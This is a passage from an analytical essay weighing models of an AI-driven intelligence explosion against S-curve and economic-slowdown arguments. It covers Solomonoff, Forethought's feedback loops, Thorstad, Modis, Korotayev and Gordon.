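This is because each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. If φ is one half, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and if φ is 1, all doublings take the same time. If φ is 2, each takes half as long, which gives the hyperbola in the earlier table.

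Even when the exponent φ is above 1, infinity can be far off. The time to reach it is 1/((φ − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. At an initial rate of 5% a year, that is 20 years if φ is 2, but 200 years if φ is 1.1.

The value of φ may also change when machines replace people as researchers. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the growth rate of AI depends on the intelligence of whoever designs it. Human intelligence stays constant, so AI grows exponentially while people design it. When AI surpasses human intelligence and starts designing itself, φ rises from 1 to 2. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and initially doubles every 18 months, it reaches the human level after about ten years and becomes infinite about two years later.

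These numbers are only illustrative. In this model, growth is perfectly exponential until the changeover, so past data fit any assumption about later growth equally well and can't show which is right. A more gradual changeover might be visible in advance as an upward bend on a logarithmic chart.

### Solomonoff's model

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already worked out an example of such a takeover. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that researchers have built a machine about as capable as a human scientist and start to buy copies. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

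dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = a·c

In the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more on machines or when machines get cheaper. R is the rate of spending. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the second equation, computing improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years.

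Together, the equations give

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2.

As c grows, the c² term dominates, so this is the explosive case with φ equal to 2. Integrating from c = 1 gives the following times (Solomonoff's figures for when c reaches infinity are about a tenth of a year longer).

| Spending rate R | Community is ten times as large | Community is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 9.8 years | 11.0 years |
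| 0.01 | 20.2 years | 21.4 years |

Spending a hundred times less delays infinity by only 17 years. Below R = 0.01, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time computing takes to become ten times cheaper at the original rate. In every row, the last column is only a little over a year after the middle one, because by then machines do most of the research and the original spending rate hardly matters.

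Solomonoff guessed that hardware matching a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he took to equal the computer science community, would then have cost 100 billion dollars. He expected the total to fall to 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year would then add the equivalent of a tenth of that community annually (R = 0.1), and his model would reach infinity in about 2036. These figures cover only the hardware, and he thought the general theory of problem solving needed for the software could take one to 50 years to develop.

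He thought the infinity only marked the point where the equations break down. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. A community that size might produce as much in a year as science had in the previous century, from relativity to the laser.

The riskiest assumption is that twice as many researchers always improve computing twice as fast, however advanced it already is. If progress instead gets harder as computing advances, so that the rate of improvement is a·c/x^β, then dc/dt is proportional to c^(2/(1+β)) for large c. This exponent is above 1 whenever β is below 1, so with moderately diminishing returns c still becomes infinite in a finite time, but later.

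### Software, chips and factories

Recent models usually start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β). L is the amount of research labour, δ is its productivity, λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, better software lets the same computers do more of it, so L rises in proportion to A. As Ord explains, the exponent on A, φ, is then 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β.

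*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates from a study by Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give φ = 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 19 months.

Jones originally included λ because researchers duplicate one another's work, which would make λ at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same β, φ would be 0.99, and growth would fall just short of exponential. The explosion in this example therefore requires that doubling AI labour more than doubles the rate of progress. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff gave a reason to expect this. He noted that scientists share ideas through slow, mostly verbal channels, whereas each part of one large machine would have rapid access to all the information held by the others.

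AI progress also depends on hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops. It measures growth in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration | Possible growth in effective compute |
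|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | about 50% | about 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | about 65% | about 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build factories | about 80% | about 10^5 times, with energy captured on Earth |

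Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own work. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops combined and about 90% for all three. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

Their test for acceleration is whether doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. For software, they cite a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research labour, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range extends both above and below one, so software progress could easily either explode or fade. The case for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles their output, and any improvement in their design makes output more than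 double unless scarce materials limit production.

Davidson and colleagues find three outcomes fairly plausible, depending on which loops are strong enough to sustain acceleration. If software and chip design aren't, progress might start at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up as robots build more factories. Alternatively, software might improve about a thousandfold in a burst, then stall until hardware catches up. In the fastest case, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other loops.

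Ord shows that, with these delays, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for one round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by λ/β in each delay period. With the estimates above and a delay of three months, the logarithm would grow by about 39% every three months, so A itself would grow double exponentially.

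### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. He disputes the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its leading defenders haven't supplied it.

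Chalmers assumed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems. His evidence was the difference between Alan Turing, who helped found computing, and an average person. Thorstad replied that one case from a field's earliest days can't show that returns stay high after researchers have made the easy discoveries.

Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who derived hyperbolic growth by assuming that AI gets easier to improve as it gets better. Bostrom argued that a system doubling every 18 months under constant effort would fit this assumption, comparing that pace to Moore's law. But Thorstad points out that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than staying constant.

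This does refute Bostrom's use of Moore's law, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop would fade. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings, and over the same 43 years transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors. Ideas became much harder to find, yet the return was well above the one doubling needed to keep the loop from fading. Davidson and colleagues also use a figure of about five for hardware. They accept that the figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled, since chip research also needs equipment and money.

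Bottlenecks are a harder problem for the optimists. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad applies this argument to algorithms and to the physical work behind better hardware, such as mining, construction and power generation. Such a limit would rule out endless acceleration, but it would still allow a large one-time speedup, such as AI research making a decade of progress in a year.

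His point about physical limits likewise shows only that growth must stop somewhere, and it could go a long way first. Davidson and colleagues get their figure for software by assuming that the first human-level AI will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn. They then add a further ten-million-fold improvement beyond the human brain, with very wide uncertainty.

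Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds hard to believe. The chess example is weak, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. But he reasonably asks anyone who claims that intelligence will grow a thousandfold to explain what that means and why it would make AI that much better at research.

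Jones's equation partly avoids this problem, because it needs only an amount of research labour. In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a reply to sceptics including Thorstad, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume that this amount rises in proportion to effective compute. A commenter on their online summary objected that AI copies all have the same blind spots, and that running five chatbots doesn't make research ideas five times as good. One of the pair replied that copies of Ava, a hypothetical talented engineer, could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that hires more people has to accept less talented ones. The commenter agreed that the first few copies would add proportionately, but not that a whole company of Avas would. The disagreement matters because the feedback loop needs returns to hold up across many doublings of the workforce.

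Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also separate the strong claim that Thorstad attacks from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's objections are strongest against explosions that take hours or days. Davidson and colleagues also consider those very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take months to train.

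### What Vinge expected if there were no singularity

In 1993 Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve hardware further. One possible cause was that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this might seem like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

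In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge described a scenario in which software problems prevent the singularity. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", programming would remain a job for software engineers, and large automation projects would fail more and more spectacularly. Buyers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, so manufacturers would slow down and Moore's law would fail even without a physical barrier. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would be the last to stagnate.

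A slowdown in chips is therefore not enough to confirm this account, because chips could also slow down for physical reasons. The signs to look for are failing software and falling demand. The first sign on Vinge's list already looks doubtful, because Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. That figure measures running time, not useful research, so it doesn't show that the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate.

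Vinge sketched three long-term futures without a singularity. In one, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War returns and may end in catastrophe. In another, a golden age, population peacefully declines for a time and living standards become high everywhere. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age, but still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

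## The case that growth levels off, and the dispute over milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, agrees that growth can look explosive for a long time. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that every exponential in nature or society is the early part of an S-curve. He thinks change as a whole also follows an S-curve and reached its midpoint in the 1990s.

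Biologists use the logistic curve to describe animal populations that grow until they run short of food, and Modis also applies it to epidemics, rumours and sales of new products.

Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve takes over when an old one flattens. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves itself traces a larger S-curve, which levels off in turn. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. Both have obvious limits, the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. The dispute is over whether technology as a whole has a limit anywhere near its present level, and these examples don't help to settle it.

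The method works well when growth has a real ceiling. Modis fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when some forecasts were catastrophic, and projected that they would level off in the 1990s at 2.3% of all deaths. They did level off near that share by 1995, then fell as better medication arrived. He was less successful with Microsoft Windows. He thought that Windows XP, then the longest-lived version, marked the midpoint of the system's growth, and that later versions would be replaced sooner and sooner. But Windows 10 lasted more than six years before Windows 11 replaced it, longer than XP had.

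### Why early data can't decide

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and we want to know whether it is growing exponentially or towards a ceiling. The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves that start with almost the same growth rate.

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

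When the exponential has grown tenfold, the logistic with a ceiling of 100 is only 8% behind, a difference that noisy data can easily hide. The two are easy to tell apart when the exponential reaches 100, but by then the logistic is at 50, half its ceiling. It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from early figures, because a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the second row by only 8%.

Modis's own work on world population shows how much the ceiling of an S-curve can depend on the choice of data. His curve for 1900 to 2009 has a ceiling of about nine billion people. When he instead fitted the past two thousand years, at fifty-year intervals, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, to be reached by about 2700. He put the uncertainty on that figure at up to 75% either way, but even the low end is nearly fifty times the first ceiling.

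To get around this problem, Modis claimed in *There Will Be No Singularity* that any trend that now looks about to explode can grow only by another factor of seven to ten. Once an S-curve passes 13% of its ceiling, it falls visibly behind the matching exponential, so a trend that still looks exponential must be below that level. He also argued that a process that has reached less than 10% of its potential can't yet seriously affect society, and compared it to a tree seedling still small enough for a rabbit to eat.

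The second step seems wrong to me as a general principle of growth, because a technology's effect depends on its actual level, not on its distance from a limit nobody has observed.

Computing is a clear counterexample to Modis's rule. It already mattered a great deal in 2005, so under the rule it could have grown at most tenfold after that. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. Modis could answer that this growth came from several successive S-curves, but then his rule doesn't limit the total growth across a series of them.

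Modis has also predicted ceilings for particular technologies too early. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to increase less than eightfold before leveling off by the late 2020s. He also thought the rapid spread of the internet had ended for the time being. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fitted S-curves to newer data on graphics chips and internet users, and found that both would approach saturation only after 2035. The comparison is loose for transistors because Modis studied microprocessors, not graphics chips.

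### Twenty-eight milestones

Modis's claim about change as a whole rests on a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He collected 302 events from timelines by scientists, museums and encyclopaedias, and made each cluster of dates a milestone. He usually says that he had thirteen sources, but in 2012 he acknowledged that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another had arrived without dates, which he added himself. Some data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

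To measure change from the list of 28 milestones, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The change a milestone brings, which he also calls complexity, is therefore inversely proportional to the gap after it, and the calculation uses only the milestones' dates. The Industrial Revolution, which he dates to 1777, came 123 years before the next milestone, a cluster around 1900 that includes modern physics, radio and the aeroplane. That cluster came 50 years before the transistor and nuclear energy, so by his rule it brought about two and a half times as much change as the Industrial Revolution.

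Kurzweil plotted the same milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* and took the shrinking gaps between them as evidence that a singularity was approaching. Modis reviewed the book and complained in *The Singularity Myth* (2005) that it lacked scientific rigour. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the data and used each to predict dates for the next five milestones.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
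|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis's curve is exponential in the number of the milestone, not in years. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit in before about 2022, and growth in calendar time is hyperbolic. The dates are also Modis's own. Kurzweil used the milestones to argue for acceleration but expected the singularity around 2045.

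Modis acknowledged that the two curves fit the 15 billion years of history about equally well, except at the last data point, the 45 years between the milestones of 1950 and 1995. The exponential implies a gap of about 29 years there, which would have put a milestone around 1979, when personal computers were starting to sell. Adding the personal computer to the list at that date changes the last gaps from 50 and 45 years to 50, 29 and 16, and removes the sign of levelling off. The disagreement about whether change has peaked therefore depends on whether the personal computer deserves its own entry.

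*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives a physical reason to expect a peak. When cream mixes into coffee, disorder (entropy) keeps rising, but complexity rises and then falls, because both the separate layers and the final uniform mixture are easy to describe. Modis proposed that complexity is the rate at which entropy grows, so complexity must peak when entropy is halfway up its S-curve.

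The coffee cup is a closed system, though, whereas the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. Modis himself says the milestones describe an open system. Even in a closed system, his argument implies only that complexity peaks at some point. It gives no reason to think the peak came in the 1990s.

### Scoring the forecasts

By Modis's count, the exponential fit has failed completely. In 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for the milestone it predicted for 2009. He later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that three milestones were overdue, and by 2024 he counted five. It is hard to name five events between 2009 and 2021 that compare with the internet or nuclear energy.

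That is poor evidence for the logistic fit, however, because a steady rate of one milestone every 45 or 50 years would also have produced none between 1995 and 2021. Modis had also warned that the date at which his exponential becomes infinite could easily be wrong by more than 20 years, so a missed date in 2009 is weak evidence by itself. The logistic fit can't be tested on its own first predicted date until 2033.

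Modis also chooses which events count as milestones. His past milestones are broad clusters, and the one for 1950 includes DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik. He could have made a similar cluster around 2010 from smartphones, social media and gene editing. A woman once told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would remember either one in a thousand years.

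The compilers also disagree about whether a milestone has to be an advance. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, who supplied one of Modis's timelines, included two future milestones. In the first, people devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear.

The AI of the 2020s is the most obvious candidate for milestone 29. Modis suggested in 2024 that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and biotechnology might together form the milestone he expected in 2033. If later historians date it to 2023 instead, it will have come ten years earlier than his logistic fit predicted and fourteen years later than his exponential fit predicted. The gap since the internet would be 28 years, the shortest on his list. By his own rule, the internet would then have brought more change than any earlier milestone, and about a third more than the maximum his logistic curve allows.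 That would count against the claim that change has stopped accelerating, although one more gap would be weak evidence, as the last one was.

### Do the gaps shrink only in memory?

A more basic objection applies to both fits. People remember and record recent events in more detail than distant ones, so the gaps between events in any list of important events will tend to shrink closer to the date the list was written.

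The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection against a list of his own. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he found that major developments over 40,000 years fall at intervals that keep halving and converge on about 2040. Counting back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes, he placed agriculture 128 lifetimes earlier, writing 64, the start of the industrial revolution four, and the first commercial computers one. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. He advised readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the convergence himself.

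Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 doing the same exercise. Western book printing arrived around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals had kept halving, they would have converged on 1540.

He suggested that people, and perhaps whole societies, give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from four to eight. If a list has the same number of entries for each doubling of distance into the past, the density of entries is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date of an entry and T is the year someone compiles the list. This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at T. Somebody listing events this way in 1900 might choose 1800, 1850, 1875 and so on, and history would appear to converge on 1900.

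A better test of this is to look at what people calculated at the time. Henry Adams, writing in 1909, expected thought to reach its limit in 1921, although he gave 2025 as an alternative date. Deleting the twentieth century from Modis's list wouldn't be a fair test, because the list has no milestone between 1777 and 1900, and someone writing in 1900 would surely have included railways and the telegraph.

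Modis conceded much of this in 2012, in a closing passage where he played devil's advocate. He wrote that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". If that is true, it undermines his S-curve as well as Kurzweil's singularity, because both men relied on the same gaps between milestones. The objection shows only that a list of this kind would look much the same whether change had been steady or accelerating.

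### Panov, Korotayev and a second list

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, at about the same time as Modis compiled his and without knowing of it. Korotayev (2018) compared the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The lists had no sources in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists.

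Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, calculated a rate for each event on the two lists by dividing one by the number of years to the next event. He then fitted the curve y = C/(t* − t), where y is the rate in events per year and t* is the date at which it becomes infinite. Modis's list gave C = 2.05 and t* = 2029, and Panov's gave C = 1.89 and t* = 2027. On the curve for Modis's list, major shifts came about once a century around 1829, once a millennium around the year 29, and once in ten thousand years around 18,000 BC. Both curves explained 99.9% of the variation (R² = 0.999).

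That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the gaps range from decades to billions of years and Korotayev fitted them on a logarithmic scale. Almost any list whose gaps shrink roughly in proportion to their age will score close to 100%. Even if every gap were wrong by a factor of one and a half, the fit would still explain more than 99% of the variation. The estimated date of the singularity depends almost entirely on the last few gaps, because moving it by thirty years makes no visible difference to the fit for events thousands of years ago. With C fixed at 2.05, Modis's last three gaps, taken separately, imply dates of 2030, 2003 and 2042. Panov used a different method on his own list and got 2004.

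Korotayev considers the agreement between the lists strong evidence because their authors worked independently. But independent authors can share a bias if everyone remembers the past in the same way. The lists also differ a good deal. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, with little overlap. If different events still produce the same curve, the curve may come from how people space events as much as from the events themselves.

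Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, replied to this objection, which he framed in terms of the Weber–Fechner law. This is a rule in psychology that people notice relative differences rather than absolute ones, so a decade seems long in recent history and negligible in the Stone Age. He agreed that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but concluded that real acceleration is the main explanation for these two series.

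His best evidence is world population, which followed the same kind of hyperbola for many centuries and also reaches infinity around 2027 on that curve. Population estimates don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Korotayev also cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's human-era transitions and the next, while the gaps shrank by about the same factor. This second finding adds less than it seems to, because it follows automatically if both curves are hyperbolas that reach infinity on the same date. Population data can support only the human part of a list that begins four billion years ago.

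Other work by the same group deals more directly with technology. Korotayev (2022) noted that Panov mentions major technological breakthroughs when describing seven of eight transitions. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, reported that a hyperbola also fits 40,000 years of technological growth, with an R² of 0.99. They measured that growth using their own theory of production revolutions, so the result still depends on what they count as a revolution.

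Korotayev treats the date as a sign that a long period of acceleration is ending, not that the rate of change will become infinite. He thinks the slowdown began decades earlier, as it did for population in the early 1970s, and he kept this interpretation in a 2025 edition of the analysis. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, instead read similar calculations as pointing to a crucial turning point for civilisation around the middle of the century. In another 2025 article, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev gave a probability close to one that human-level AI would arrive by 2027 to 2029, and with it the start of a technological singularity. Korotayev has connected nearly the same dates with both a slowdown and a singularity, which suggests that the curve is weak evidence of what should happen when it ends.

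### An S-curve forecast for AI

Jin and colleagues applied the S-curve argument to AI alone. They modelled its history as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of research, and fitted the model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The three waves had midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. The researchers concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024, and that the present wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrived. Counts of AI papers up to 2023 gave almost the same midpoint.

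The model fit the data much better than a plain exponential, explaining 99.96% of the variation against 94.5%. But a curve that researchers often use for financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, explained 99.95% of the variation in the total number of systems. The two were practically tied on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The S-curves fit clearly better for systems from universities alone. For AI as a whole, though, a model of levelling off and one of accelerating growth fit the data almost equally well.

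The fitted ceilings are also surprising in a paper that argues against a singularity. They are about 15 systems for the first wave, 63 for the second and 1,665 for the third. Each wave levels off, but the second ceiling is about four times the first, and the third is about 26 times the second. Kurzweil could accept this pattern as an illustration of his own theory. The larger ceilings may partly reflect a growing industry that publicises more systems. Deciding which systems are well known also raises the same difficulty as choosing milestones.

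AI kept advancing quickly after the supposed peak, and by August 2026 OpenAI's coding agents were running for more hours than its staff worked. This doesn't refute the forecast, which concerns the number of systems and not what they can do. The growth rate of a logistic curve also changes little near its peak. The fitted curve predicts that new systems will still be appearing at about 92% of the peak rate at the end of 2026, a drop too small to detect in a count of this kind. By 2030 the predicted rate is about a third below the peak, which would allow a test of the forecast, provided that nobody explains a miss by proposing a fourth wave.

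## The case that progress has slowed

Modis put the peak of change in the 1990s. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, puts it around the middle of the twentieth century. His evidence is measured output, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. His claim is about the percentage growth rate, the same quantity that proponents of the acceleration thesis say is rising.

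### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, traced income per person in the leading economy, which he took to be Britain until 1906 and the United States afterwards. Income took five centuries to triple, from about $1,150 in 1300 to $3,450 in 1800 (in 2005 prices), and then about a century to nearly double. American income doubled in the 28 years after 1929 and again in the 31 years after 1957. Doubling times were therefore shrinking until the middle of the twentieth century, as they do in superexponential growth. Gordon suggested that the next doubling could take about a century. He got that figure from an exercise he called a "provocative fantasy", in which he drew a smooth curve designed to bring growth back to its medieval rate of 0.2% by 2100, so it is not evidence of a slowdown.

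Gordon's explanation of the peak is more substantial. The first industrial revolution brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. Its spin-offs, such as air conditioning and motorways, were still spreading in the 1960s. He argues that many of these changes could happen only once. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and running water could eliminate that work only once. A country that has gone from 75% rural to 80% urban can't repeat the move. Passenger planes were flying at 550 miles per hour by 1958, and they now fly slightly slower to save fuel.

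The next table gives the growth of American output per hour worked. The first row comes from Gordon (2016), *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, and the others from Gordon (2018), *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*.

| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% | 47 years |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 25 years |
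| 1970–2006 | 1.75% | 40 years |
| 2006–2016 | 0.97% | 72 years |

More education and more capital per worker added about as much to growth before 1920 as they did between 1920 and 1970 and from 1970 to 2014. Gordon therefore credits the faster growth of the middle period to total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, which grew almost three times as fast then as in the other two periods. Modica (2017) points out in *Productivity and progress* that total factor productivity also captures how well people organise production, so it isn't a pure measure of technology.

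Computers did revive growth in output per hour, which averaged 2.5% a year between 1996 and 2004 but only 1.3% from then until 2012. Gordon calculated that an hour's work in 2012 would have produced $49.60 if the slow trend of 1972 to 1996 had continued, and $83.20 if the fast trend of 1948 to 1972 had continued. The actual figure was $53.90, so the digital economy made up about 13% of the difference. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), Gordon describes offices and shops that changed completely between 1970 and 2005 and then hardly changed.

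One objection is that output statistics leave out much of what computers provide, such as free online services. Gordon replies persuasively that the statistics left out even more before 1970, including the value of indoor plumbing and the fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950. He argues that correcting both periods would make the slowdown look worse.

Gordon's favourite thought experiment is less fair. He asks audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets, and they laugh because the choice is so easy. But he is comparing ten years of inventions with one of the most valuable improvements of the past 150 years. Plumbing took decades to reach most homes, and it would also be harder to give up than the inventions of many single decades before 1970.

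The bigger gap in the argument is that it concerns only old inventions. Someone in 1870 could have said, correctly, that the railway could happen only once, and electricity still came. To show that growth will stay slow, Gordon also has to show that new inventions matter less than the old ones did, and for this he relies on the disappointing record of computers up to 2016. He doesn't claim that innovation is over. He forecast that output per hour would grow 1.20% a year from 2015 to 2040, close to the 1.38% average since 1970 excluding the revival. His much lower forecast for the typical household's income growth, 0.3% a year after taxes and benefits, is mainly due to ageing, inequality and public debt, so it is weak evidence about technology.

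The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has bet against him. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029, according to the terms quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

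Gordon's earlier essay *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870* suggested, more radically, that slow growth may be normal, since growth was also slow in the late nineteenth century, and that economists should perhaps be explaining the burst between about 1913 and 1972. If so, the acceleration was a single wave, and anyone who extrapolated from its rise would have badly overestimated later growth.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a similar diagnosis in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) but was more hopeful about the future. He argued that Americans had lived off "low-hanging fruit" (free land, major technological breakthroughs, and bright children who had never had the chance of a good education), most of which was gone by the 1970s. Cowen considered the internet a real breakthrough, but thought much of its benefit was free enjoyment that produced little income or employment.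 He expected the stagnation to end when science produced another set of breakthroughs. This makes his version harder to refute than Gordon's, because both a long stagnation and a sudden recovery would fit it.

### Innovations per head

Cowen reproduced a graph by Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, who had dated the peak of innovation much earlier. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. Innovations per head peaked in 1873. By 2005 the rate had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, about the same as in 1600, and Huebner expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. His second measure, American patents per head, peaked in 1915.

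Dividing by population greatly changes the result. The world had roughly 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005. Huebner's rate of seven innovations a year per billion people in both years therefore means about four innovations in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, more than ten times as many. Because the population also grew after 1873, the rate per person could have fallen by three quarters since then without any fall in the yearly number.

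The rate per head is still useful for judging how inventive people are, or how much each additional person adds. But it is a poor measure of how fast technology changes, because everyone can use an invention, no matter how many people there are.

John Smart, who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied in *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World* (2005) that a growing share of innovation takes place inside machines and technical systems, where people rarely notice it. A historian lists the car as an invention but not the thousands of later improvements to the software that controls its engine. Smart is probably right that such a list undercounts recent work. Historians may also need decades to recognise which inventions were important. But hidden innovations should eventually make products better or cheaper, so Smart's reply needs evidence from measured performance or productivity,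 and Gordon's figures are not encouraging.

Huebner's finding also conflicts with the milestone lists, whose compilers seem to include too many recent events. Counts from one history book show a falling rate and other lists show a rising one, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

### More researchers for the same progress

A better approach is to compare the progress in a field with the effort that went into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for several industries and for the American economy as a whole. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes their conclusion, states the equation they used:

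productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues measured growth as a yearly percentage. They calculated an "effective" number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay wouldn't count as more research. They then divided growth by this number to get research productivity.

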